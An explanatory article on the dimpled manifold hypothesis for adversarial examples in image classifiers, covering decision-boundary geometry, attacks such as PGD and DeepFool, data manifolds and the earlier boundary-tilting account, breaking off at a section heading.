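# The dimpled manifold hypothesis of adversarial examples and the debate over it

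## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the data manifold

The dimpled manifold hypothesis is a proposed explanation for a weakness in neural networks that classify images. An attacker can usually take an image x that such a network labels correctly and add a perturbation d, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong label. The changed image, x + d, is called an adversarial example. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, attributed the weakness to the shape of the surface that separates one label from another, and to how closely that surface follows the region where real photographs lie.

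In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such perturbations for every image they tried and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues made the discovery independently in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017) and used it to get malicious PDF files past detectors.

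### Scores, boundaries and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as planes, cats and ships, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Each photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, also written L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values.

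A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, say cat and dog, we can define the score function f(x) as the cat score minus the dog score, so that a positive value means cat and a negative value means dog. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0, meaning the two scores are equal. Because one equation removes one degree of freedom, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions. It is a line in a plane, a surface in a room, and a 3,071-dimensional surface in the space of CIFAR-10 images. Degenerate exceptions exist, but according to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), they have probability zero for ordinary two-class networks built from smooth functions. With ten classes, there is such a boundary between each pair of classes whose regions touch.

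The gradient of f at x is a list of n numbers, each giving the rate at which the score rises as one colour value rises. Read as an arrow, it points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness. A short step of length s, at an angle θ to the gradient, changes the score by about s · ‖∇f(x)‖ · cos θ. To reach the boundary from an image with a positive score, the step has to bring the score down by f(x). It does so over the shortest distance when it runs directly against the gradient, since any other direction wastes part of the step on sideways movement. Setting the change equal to the score gives

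distance to the boundary ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The formula is exact for a linear score, whose boundary is flat. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove this for a family of distance measures in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*.

For example, if the score is 3 and the gradient's length is 10, the boundary is 0.3 away. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, each value changes by 0.3/√3,072, or about 0.0054, which is little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A path at 60 degrees to the gradient would have to be twice as long. A path in a random direction would typically have to be about 17 long, because in 3,072 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically around 0.018. This is why random noise has to be much larger than an attack to change the label. On handwritten digits,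 Szegedy and colleagues reduced networks' accuracy to zero with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

The formula depends on the ratio of the score to the length of the gradient, so a steep gradient alone does not show that the boundary is close. Multiplying f by ten makes both the score and the gradient ten times as large, but the boundary does not move.

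Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula gives only a first estimate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore applies it repeatedly. The method treats the score as linear, takes the step the formula gives, recomputes the score and gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, each step goes towards the boundary that the formula estimates is nearest. For the GoogLeNet network, the average perturbation was about 0.2 per cent of the length of the image. This figure is an upper bound on the average distance to the boundary, because a better attack might cross the boundary closer to the original image.

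### Projected gradient descent

Most of the experiments on the dimpled manifold use a different attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It works within a fixed budget ε, the greatest length the perturbation may have. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of a loss, meaning a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.
2. Rescale that gradient to a small fixed length.
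3. Add it to the perturbation built up so far.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it back to ε, and bring any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back inside it.

The fourth step is the projection. Biggio and colleagues had a version of it in 2013. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues used steps of 0.04 and a budget of 0.5, allowed at most 50 rounds, and stopped as soon as the label changed.

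Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established PGD as a standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD was still the standard benchmark attack at the end of 2025. Much of this literature measures a perturbation by the largest change to any single colour value, the L∞ distance, instead of by Euclidean length. The two measures give very different numbers for the same perturbation, so sizes can be compared only when they use the same measure.

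### The data manifold

A manifold is a surface with k dimensions inside a space of n dimensions. It may curve, but a small enough patch of it looks flat. A sheet of paper hanging in a room is a two-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional space. It takes three numbers to locate a point in the room but only two to locate a point on the sheet. From a point on the sheet, two independent directions run along the paper, and the third leads off it.

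The idea that natural images lie on or near a manifold whose dimension k is far smaller than the dimension n of the input space rests on two observations. First, 3,072 colour values chosen at random produce static and practically never a photograph, so photographs fill almost none of the available space. Second, every photograph has others close to it, such as slightly brighter versions or ones with slightly more contrast, so photographs are not isolated points in that space.

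Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows like r to the power k, so k can be estimated from how these distances spread out. They obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they counted, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with n = 150,528. As a check, they ran the method on artificial images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimate was near ten. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used another neighbour-based estimator and found about 20 dimensions for a single CIFAR-10 class. They warn that their estimator underestimates the dimension unless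 the number of samples is enormous. The true values may therefore be higher, though a k close to n looks very unlikely.

At any point of the manifold there is a flat k-dimensional space that just touches it, like a board held against the curled sheet. This is the tangent plane. It allows any perturbation to be split into an on-manifold part, which lies along the plane, and an off-manifold part, perpendicular to it. The lengths obey Pythagoras:

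‖d‖² = ‖d_on‖² + ‖d_off‖².

If the sheet lies horizontally, the perturbation (0.03, 0.04, 0.12) has an on-manifold part of length 0.05, an off-manifold part of length 0.12 and a total length of 0.13. For images, a small on-manifold step produces another plausible photograph, while an off-manifold step produces an image that is not quite a plausible photograph, even if people cannot see the difference.

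Nobody can write down the manifold of natural images explicitly, so experimenters have to estimate its tangent planes. Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code as closely as possible. The decoder's possible outputs form a k-dimensional surface, which they used as an approximation of the manifold. To estimate the tangent plane at an image, they encoded the image, changed one of the k numbers slightly, decoded the result and recorded how the picture had changed. Repeating this for each number produces k small changes, which together span the plane.

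The estimate has two weak points. First, whoever builds the autoencoder chooses the estimate's dimension. The code had 128 numbers for CIFAR-10, several times the dimension Pope and colleagues measured, and Shamir and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated k. Second, the plane touches the surface at the reconstructed image rather than the original. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between the two on CIFAR-10. If their mean squared error is per colour value, the distance would be only about 0.55, but even that is larger than the perturbations they studied, which averaged about 0.3.

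Treating image data as a single smooth manifold is an idealisation. Pope and colleagues concede that one cannot be sure a collection of images resembles a sample from a manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that common image collections fit a union of separate manifolds better than a single one, with different classes on disconnected pieces that can differ in dimension. Researchers who want to know the manifold exactly have to construct the data themselves, as in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), where the two classes are concentric spheres.

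### The flat picture and what it leaves unexplained

Shamir and colleagues call a drawing that lectures and papers often use to introduce adversarial examples highly misleading. It shows a square with a cluster of red dots on one side, a cluster of blue dots on the other and a curved line between them. The dots are training images and the line is the decision boundary, which training has placed as far from both clusters as it can. Pushing a red dot across the line towards the blue cluster makes an adversarial example.

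The idea that the decision boundary runs halfway between the classes doesn't fit the measured distances. If it were right, an image's distance from the boundary would be about half its distance from the nearest image of another class. Risse and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest image of another class for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found values from 3.61 to 18.57. Even for the closest pair, a halfway boundary would be about 1.8 away, but the perturbations of Shamir and colleagues crossed the boundary at an average distance of about 0.3.

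The boundary does not have to be so near the data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no perturbation smaller than r can fool. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. A move shorter than r leaves the original class less than r away and every other class more than r away, so the answer cannot change. In CIFAR-10 they found no two training images of different classes closer than 0.212 in L∞ distance, which allows an r of 0.106. They measured only the images in the collection, so extending the guarantee to all photographs takes a further assumption. Still, ordinary training falls far short of the robustness that is possible. A small, conventionally trained network that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 got 99 per cent of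 test images wrong once the attacker could shift each colour value by 4/255, or about 0.016.

An image can be close to a decision boundary in many directions, not only the one towards the other cluster that the flat drawing suggests. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found the shortest path from each to a boundary, then the shortest path at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance increased slowly. For a conventionally trained network, the perturbations remained hard to see through the first fifty directions, and the boundary was also close in most of the directions between them. Salvatore and colleagues reached a compatible result by sampling the inputs that a conventional network confidently assigns to a class. These inputs spread over about 3,060 of the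 3,072 available dimensions, which leaves almost any image close to the region of almost any class.

It is not settled why training leaves the boundary right beside the images when there is so much room between the classes. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still treated the existence of adversarial examples as an open problem. Shamir and colleagues hold that training first pulls the boundary close to the data manifold and then bends it into shallow dimples around the training images, so the smallest perturbation that crosses it is tiny and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin had argued in 2016 that the boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the perturbations change real features of the data, patterns that predict the label but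 that people do not notice.

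## The dimpled manifold account of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel

Shamir and colleagues start from the fact that a decision boundary divides the whole input space, but the network is trained only on images that lie on or near a lower-dimensional data manifold. Any boundary that passes on the correct side of every training image fits the data, regardless of its shape elsewhere. They argue that, of these boundaries, training produces one that nearly coincides with the manifold.

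They illustrate the idea with k = 2 and n = 3. The data manifold is a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of cat images and clusters of guacamole images scattered over it. The pairing comes from a demonstration that Shamir (2023) showed a lecture audience in *The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks*, in which a perturbation changed a network's answer from a kind of cat, at 88 per cent confidence, to guacamole, at 99 per cent.

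Position on the sheet determines the label, and height is irrelevant. Shamir and colleagues nevertheless claim that a trained boundary is a nearly horizontal surface that follows the sheet, rather than a set of vertical walls that span the cube's height and separate the cat clusters from the guacamole clusters. The surface dips slightly below each cat cluster and rises slightly above each guacamole cluster, and these bends are the dimples. The network labels everything above the boundary cat and everything below it guacamole, so a small vertical step is enough to change its answer.

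### How training would bend the boundary

Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of pliable metal and the training updates to tiny hammer blows. The argument has five steps:

1. A new network has random weights, so its boundary starts in a random position. In some regions it passes well above the data manifold and in others well below it.
2. Where the boundary is above the manifold, the network labels all the images guacamole. The guacamole images are already right and exert no pressure. The cat images are wrong, so each update pulls the boundary down towards them.
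3. Where the boundary is below the manifold, the network labels all the images cat. Only the guacamole images are wrong, and each update pulls the boundary up towards them.
4. In both regions the boundary moves towards the manifold. As Shamir put it in the lecture, no force pushes it away. After a few passes through the training data, it lies close to the manifold wherever there are images. This is the clinging phase.
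5. Some images are still on the wrong side. Further updates push the boundary a little below each cat cluster and a little above each guacamole cluster. This is the slower dimpling phase.

Shamir and colleagues contrast the result with a boundary that has to pass between clusters within the sheet. Passing a cluster on one side can make it harder for such a boundary to fit the next one. A boundary that goes over one cluster and under another avoids this problem, as long as the clusters do not overlap. They infer that training should reach much the same boundary from any random start.

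The argument requires the boundary to start out roughly parallel to the manifold, so that the pushes are vertical. This would be unusual in three dimensions, where a randomly tilted boundary could just as well cut across the sheet, but it is typical in 3,072 dimensions. In this respect the drawing represents real networks better than it appears to. If the direction perpendicular to the boundary is random and k = 128, only about 128/3,072 of its squared length, or 4 per cent, lies along the manifold, and the direction makes an angle of about 78 degrees with the manifold.

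The claim that correctly classified images exert no pressure is only approximately true, because they still push the boundary away weakly. The usual training loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is positive when the image is classified correctly. The push from an image is proportional to the steepness of this loss, which is 1/(1 + e^s). This is 0.95 for a badly misclassified image with s = −3, 0.5 for an image on the boundary, and 0.05 for a well-classified image with s = 3. Early in training, the pushes from misclassified images dominate, and the net movement can be towards the manifold. Later, the weak pushes from correctly classified images can keep deepening the dimples, so the metal-sheet argument needs a further reason why they stay shallow.

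### Why a steep gradient would make training easier

The reason, according to Shamir and colleagues, is the steepness of the score. Near the boundary, the score at an image is roughly the depth of its dimple multiplied by the length of the perpendicular gradient. To give a cat image a score of 5, a network with a gradient of length 1 has to place the boundary 5 below the image. With a gradient of length 100, the boundary only has to be 0.05 below. A neighbouring guacamole cluster needs a dimple of similar depth in the opposite direction, so the boundary has to swing sharply between neighbours if the gradient is small, but can bend gently if it is large.

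Shamir and colleagues add that networks can easily produce steep gradients, because each neuron sums a very large number of inputs and their small contributions add up. The drawback is that a shallower dimple takes a smaller perturbation to cross. They call ease of training and nearby adversarial examples "two sides of the same coin".

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example makes it possible to calculate these quantities. Let the data lie on the horizontal line z = 0.5, with cats at x = 0, 2, 4 and so on, and guacamoles at x = 1, 3, 5 and so on. Let the score be

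f(x, z) = (z − 0.5) + a · cos(πx), with a > 0.

On the line the first term is zero, so the score is +a at each cat and −a at each guacamole. The sign of the cosine does not depend on a, so each point on the line gets the same label for every positive a. The decision boundary, where f = 0, is the wave z = 0.5 − a · cos(πx). It passes below each cat and above each guacamole at a distance of a, so a is the depth of the dimples.

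With a = 0.05, a cat at x = 0 reaches the boundary after moving 0.05 straight down. Along the line, the label changes only at x = 0.5, ten times as far away. The vertical route is the shortest whenever a is less than 1/π, or about 0.32, and the gradient at each data point is then (0, 1), perpendicular to the line. For larger a, the nearest point of the boundary shifts sideways. At a = 1 it is 0.48 away, almost as far as the crossing point on the line, and for very large a the wave resembles a row of vertical walls. The classifiers with a = 0.05 and a = 1 agree about every point on the line, so no test on natural data could distinguish them, but the perturbation needed to change the label is about a tenth as long for the first.

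The example proves that correct labels do not determine the depth of the dimples. It does not show that training produces shallow ones, because the score has a fixed form and a is set by hand. It also assumes that the data lie exactly on a straight line with a single perpendicular direction, whereas CIFAR-10 images have about 3,000 such directions.

It even casts some doubt on the idea that steepness makes training easier. Dividing the score by a gives

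f/a = (z − 0.5)/a + cos(πx),

so that each cat scores +1 and each guacamole −1 at any depth. The perpendicular gradient is now 1/a, which is 20 for a = 0.05. On the line, however, the score is cos(πx) whatever the value of a. The network has to produce the same oscillation along the data for a shallow dimple as for a deep one, and the steep term contributes nothing there. The boundary bends less, but the function that the network has to learn on the data is no simpler.

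On a curved manifold, a steep gradient perpendicular to the surface at one image can still help with classification, because the same direction runs partly along the surface at another image. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's experiments with artificial data fit this reading. The attack direction lay within the data's surface when that surface was flat and a straight boundary separated the labels, but was nearly perpendicular to it when the surface was curved.

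Steep perpendicular gradients can also arise without being useful. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi, 2023) showed that standard training on data in a flat, low-dimensional subspace leaves two-layer networks with large gradients perpendicular to the data, so small perturbations in those directions fool them. This is plausible because each update changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training images, which all lie in the subspace, so the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, made the networks more robust in those directions, as expected if the steepness is left over from the start of training.

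### The 2021 and 2022 versions

The June 2021 version of the paper makes three testable claims: that natural images lie on a k-dimensional manifold, with k much smaller than the input dimension n; that decision boundaries pass very close to this manifold; and that the gradient of the network's confidence is large and roughly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues thought only the gradient claim needed testing. They considered the low dimension of images common knowledge, and the closeness of the boundary equivalent to the known fact that almost every natural image has an adversarial example nearby. But if the two are equivalent, the closeness of the boundary only restates that fact and cannot explain it.

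The 2022 revision claims that training has a clinging phase followed by a dimpling phase, and that the gradients are perpendicular to the manifold. In the revised abstract, Shamir and colleagues describe clinging as typically fast and dimpling as typically slow. They also state that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with correct labels, mainly deepens the dimples. In this version, the boundary comes to lie close to the images through a process that experimenters can follow during training. A boundary that was already close to the images before training would fit the 2021 claim but count against the 2022 claim of two phases.

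The paper seems to have appeared only on the preprint server arXiv. *Publications*, a list on Melamed's website, runs to 2026 and includes papers at the NeurIPS and CVPR conferences, but it gives this paper only as a preprint.

### The size of perturbations

If the dimples are shallow, every image is close to the boundary, and a small perturbation is enough to cross it. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain how a network can tell real cats from real guacamole and still label an input right beside every cat as guacamole. They call this input pseudo-guacamole. It is just below the cat, on the guacamole side of the boundary, but it is not a natural image of guacamole. The real images of cats and guacamole stay apart on the manifold.

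Pseudo-images do exist: when Salvatore and colleagues sampled the inputs that a conventional network confidently assigns to each CIFAR-10 class, all ten classes yielded images that looked like noise. But any decision boundary produces such inputs, because a network labels every point of the input space and almost none of those points are photographs. If the boundary consisted of vertical walls, there would still be pseudo-guacamole above and below the real guacamole images. The dimpled manifold account adds only the claim that pseudo-guacamole lies close to the cat images.

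High dimension alone can bring the boundary close to an image. For a linear score f(x) = w · x with random, untrained weights w, the distance from an image x to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖, which is typically a little less than ‖x‖/√n. The quantity ‖x‖/√n is the root mean square of the image's colour values, which cannot exceed 1 however many pixels there are. If it is 0.5, half of all such random boundaries pass within 0.34 of the image. For the trained CIFAR-10 network that Shamir and colleagues attacked, the average distance was about 0.3.

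Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved a similar result for random networks that are not linear. The simplest case is a network whose first layer connects every neuron to all n inputs, and whose neurons respond to a negative input with the exact opposite of their response to the positive one. The proof has three steps:

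1. The random weights favour no direction, so drawing a new random network for a fixed image is equivalent to rotating the image at random for a fixed network. The rotated images form a sphere of radius ‖x‖.
2. Because the neurons respond symmetrically, positive and negative scores each take up half of this sphere.
3. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point lies within a few times ‖x‖/√n of any region that fills half of it. An input with the opposite label is therefore nearby.

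The guarantee is loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with a root mean square colour value of 0.5, an adversarial example lies within a distance of 5 with 91 per cent probability. The guarantee is also of little direct use for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, because the bound then depends on the number of values at each position, and a colour photograph has only three.

Small perturbations are therefore weak evidence for dimples, since an untrained boundary can be just as close. These results also cast doubt on the metal-sheet argument's starting assumption that the boundary is well away from the images. But high dimension does not explain why the boundary stays close as the network learns the correct labels, since Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate classifier could keep it much further away.

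In the 2023 lecture, Shamir made a bolder claim about size. He reported that a quantitative version of the model predicts an adversarial distance of about 1, almost regardless of the number of dimensions, the type of network and the training images. He gave these averages:

| Image collection | Colour values per image (n) | Distance between two images | Distance to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
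| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 9 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 19 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 132 | 1.11 |

The distance between images grows roughly in proportion to √n, while the adversarial distance does not grow. Even random linear scores produce this pattern. The value of 1 for the adversarial distance is harder to defend, because the averages in the 2021 paper's experiments were about 1.0 for MNIST, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, nearly a sevenfold range. Part of the difference may come from how confident the network had to be in its wrong answer before the attack stopped. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

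Shamir and colleagues also report that the shortest perturbations for many different cat images have very similar lengths. This would be better evidence for their account, because a boundary that runs parallel to the manifold would produce similar lengths. With a random linear score the lengths would vary widely, since nothing keeps any particular image away from the boundary.

The number of directions in which the boundary is close is harder to explain with the drawing. If a boundary is flat, any path at right angles to the shortest one runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. With nine incorrect classes for each CIFAR-10 image, nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine short paths at right angles to one another, but Paiton and colleagues found about fifty. In Shamir's picture for several classes, the class regions meet along the manifold like slices of an apple at the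 core, and the core weaves slightly so that each image falls in the right slice. This adds directions, but only a few for each class.

The boundary must therefore curve around an image in many off-manifold directions. Paiton and colleagues measured more curvature on the boundary beside test images than at points on the boundary between two test images. The proposal allows for this, because Shamir and colleagues do not specify the boundary's shape away from the images. But a drawing with only one vertical direction is a poor representation of the space around a photograph.

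### The look of perturbations

Most published adversarial perturbations look like faint static. If they moved the image towards the other class, as in the flat drawing, a perturbation that turns a cat into guacamole should look green and mushy. Shamir and colleagues explain both the static and the lack of guacamole features by the perturbation's perpendicular direction. If the nearest guacamole image lies in the direction (1, 0, …, 0), they reason, a random direction perpendicular to it has the form (0, x₂, …, xₙ), with each entry around 1/√n in size. For CIFAR-10 this is about 0.018 for each colour value, spread over the whole picture.

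In this calculation, the noise comes from picking the direction at random. Being perpendicular to the manifold doesn't contribute to it, since a random direction in the whole input space has entries of the same size. A perpendicular direction also doesn't have to look like noise, because a regular pattern such as a fine checkerboard can lead off the manifold too.

An appendix to the paper gives a different cause for the static. Many attacks limit the largest change to any single colour value, so they replace each entry of the gradient with plus or minus the same small amount, ε. An entry of 0.001 from the background and an entry of 0.1 from the edge of the object both become ε, which spreads the perturbation evenly over the image. An attack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation keeps the proportions of the gradient, so the changes concentrate on the object and around its outline.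 Shamir and colleagues find that these perturbations look "much less random". The static therefore results mostly from how these attacks measure the size of a perturbation, and is not evidence for either dimples or high dimension.

The explanation for why the perturbation contains no visible guacamole holds up better, although high dimension also accounts for part of this. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction towards any particular image, so it would contain almost no guacamole either. Shamir and colleagues also split real perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. When an attack changed the classification of an image from plane to ship, the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue, like the sea. When another changed an 8 to a 2, the on-manifold part began to open the digit's two loops. The off-manifold part caused nearly all of the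 change in the scores but was hard to interpret.

A random direction would not contain these recognisable changes, but any accurate classifier would produce them, with or without dimples, because its score for ships has to rise from real planes to real ships.

### Accuracy and robustness

Attempts to make a network robust often lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the steep gradient. Limiting the gradient forces the network to use deeper dimples with sharper turns between neighbouring clusters. The network is then harder to train, and its boundary may miss some small clusters.

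High dimension alone gives no reason to expect such a trade-off, so this explanation depends on the dimples. It also depends on the claim that shallow dimples are easier to learn, which the worked example does not support for flat data. The data do not force the trade-off. The classifiers with a = 0.05 and a = 1 are equally accurate, and Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that CIFAR-10 does not force it either. Shamir and colleagues can accept both results because they claim only that robust boundaries are harder to reach by training.

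They also use the model to explain how adversarial training can work. If the boundary ran halfway between two classes and each class gained adversarial examples on the other side, there would be no gap left for a new boundary. In their model, the new cats lie below the manifold and the new guacamoles above it, so a gap remains between the clusters. But the puzzle arises only if the boundary runs halfway between the classes, and the measured distances show that it doesn't.

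### Human vision and transfer between networks

The 2021 version also suggests why these perturbations do not fool people. Shamir and colleagues propose that the human visual system has learned large parts of the manifold of natural images through evolution and early childhood, and that it projects whatever a person sees onto that manifold. Someone who reads a handwritten 7 notices that it is a 7, and perhaps that it has a middle stroke, but not the brightness of each pixel. This projection would erase an off-manifold perturbation but would not affect one that moved the image along the manifold, as in the flat drawing.

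Shamir and colleagues did not test this on people, but their attacks on networks offer some indirect support. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much longer perturbations, and some of these changed what a person would see. For example, one attack turned a 7 into a 9 by drawing a circle at the top of the digit. However, Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial examples on the manifold, and projection would not remove those.

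Shamir and colleagues thought projection might be the best defence for future networks too, but they acknowledged that nobody could define the manifold precisely enough. Researchers have since tried a version of projection called diffusion purification, which Salvatore and colleagues describe as an attempt to return an input to the data manifold before the network classifies it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel concede that their model does not explain transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different structure and size. They call this the main remaining mystery and hope that the shape of the manifold, which is the same for every network, will help to solve it.

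A shared manifold is not enough. It gives two networks the same set of off-manifold directions, but with n = 3,072 and k = 128 this set has 2,944 dimensions, and two random directions within it have almost nothing in common. Even where there is only one such direction, two networks can place the classes on opposite sides. In the worked example, the score

f(x, z) = −(z − 0.5) + a · cos(πx)

gives every point on the line the same label as before, but the cat region now lies below the boundary. Moving a cat down by slightly more than a fools the original classifier and raises this one's score for cat. The metal-sheet argument permits both boundaries, since the random start determines which side belongs to cats. It therefore does not single out one best boundary, as Shamir and colleagues suppose. For a perturbation to transfer, something in the data or in the way people design and train networks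 has to put each class on the same side every time.

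## Boundary tilting and other earlier geometric accounts

Five years before the dimpled manifold paper, Tanay and Griffin (2016) suggested in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a decision boundary can separate the classes well and still lie very close to the data. They described a boundary that crosses the data manifold between the two classes but leans so far toward the manifold that it also passes close to the images on either side. They call this boundary tilting.

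### The objection to the linearity explanation

Tanay and Griffin were arguing against the explanation most researchers accepted at the time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose the score is w · x, where x is the list of colour values in the image and w is a list of n weights with an average size of m. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to ε can raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, which increases the score by εmn. Since ε does not depend on n, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score if the image has enough pixels.

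Tanay and Griffin reply that the score w · x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score. They tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200, which multiplies n by 51. The error rate was 2.7 per cent both times. The perturbation that made the SVM misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits grew in length from 4.6 to 31, but it stayed at about 0.16 per pixel and was just as visible.

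The reply works when the weights match the images, as they do in a trained linear classifier. With random weights, the terms of w · x largely cancel and the score grows only like √n, so extra pixels do help the attacker. Enlarging a digit also mostly repeats existing pixels instead of adding detail, so the test favours the reply.

A second experiment shows that a linear classifier in many dimensions need not have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change the classification, an attacker has to turn the black half grey, which is a clearly visible perturbation of length 35.

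They also point out that linear classifiers and deep networks fail differently. Fooling a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s takes a visible perturbation that looks like the average 3 minus the average 7. The published perturbations for GoogLeNet were faint and looked like noise. Linearity alone does not explain this difference.

### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

The smallest example of tilting has two classes on a line. One class sits at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, and x₂ is 0 for every example. Let the score be

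f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + t · x₂,

so that the weights are (1, t). Every example scores exactly +1 or −1 whatever the value of t, and accuracy is always perfect. The boundary is the line x₁ = −t · x₂, which is vertical when t = 0 and leans further towards the data as t grows. By the distance formula, each example is 1/√(1 + t²) from it.

| t | Distance to the boundary | Part of the shortest perturbation along the data | Part perpendicular to the data |
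|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

At t = 10, the shortest perturbation is a tenth as long as at t = 0 and points almost entirely off the manifold. Gradient training on these examples would never correct the tilt, because each update to the second weight is proportional to x₂, which is zero in every example.

Training would not create a tilt here either, so something else must explain why a boundary would lean. Suppose one example at (1, −0.02) has the wrong label. To fit it, the score 1 − 0.02t must be negative, so t must exceed 50. The boundary still classifies all the other examples correctly, but it is now less than 0.02 from all of them, including those of the other class, which are about two units from the mislabeled example. The classifier has made every example easy to attack by using a direction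 in which the data hardly vary to fit one bad label. Tanay and Griffin think tilting arises this way.

### Deviation angle and adversarial strength

To measure tilt, Tanay and Griffin compare a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Call the two average images i and j. The nearest-centroid boundary runs halfway between them, and its weight vector b, scaled to length 1, points from i to j. Any other linear classifier has a weight vector c, also of length 1, which they split as

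c = cos(δ) · b + sin(δ) · b⊥,

where b⊥ is perpendicular to b. The angle δ is the deviation angle. In the example above, b is (1, 0) and tan δ = t, so t = 10 means a deviation of 84 degrees.

They define the strength of adversarial examples by reflection. Let m(i) be the mirror image of i in the classifier's boundary. If the boundary is a good one, reflecting an average 3 should produce something like an average 7. If it is badly tilted, the reflection hardly moves the 3 at all. The strength for the class with average i is

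s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ),

which is 0 when the reflection lands exactly on j and approaches 90 degrees as the boundary approaches i. Working out the two distances gives

s = arctan( √(sin²δ + r²) / (cos δ + r) ),

where r is the boundary's offset from the midpoint between the averages, as a fraction of half the distance between them, and is positive when the boundary has moved away from i. Moving the boundary towards one class makes that class easier to attack and the other harder. When r is 0, the formula reduces to s = |δ|, so the strength is simply the deviation angle. The average image is then h · cos δ from the boundary, where h is half the distance between the two averages.

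A boundary cannot tilt in just any direction without losing accuracy. If it comes closer to the average image than one standard deviation of the class, measured perpendicular to the boundary, it misclassifies a sizeable share of the images. A strong tilt therefore needs a direction of very low variance. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin calculate the share of images that change label when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂:

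(1/π) · [arctan(q · tan θ₂) − arctan(q · tan θ₁)],

where q is the standard deviation along the direction of the tilt divided by the standard deviation along the untilted weight vector. With q = 0.001, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images. If the tilt is at right angles to b, it also brings the average image more than six times closer to the boundary.

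### Three types of adversarial example and the role of regularisation

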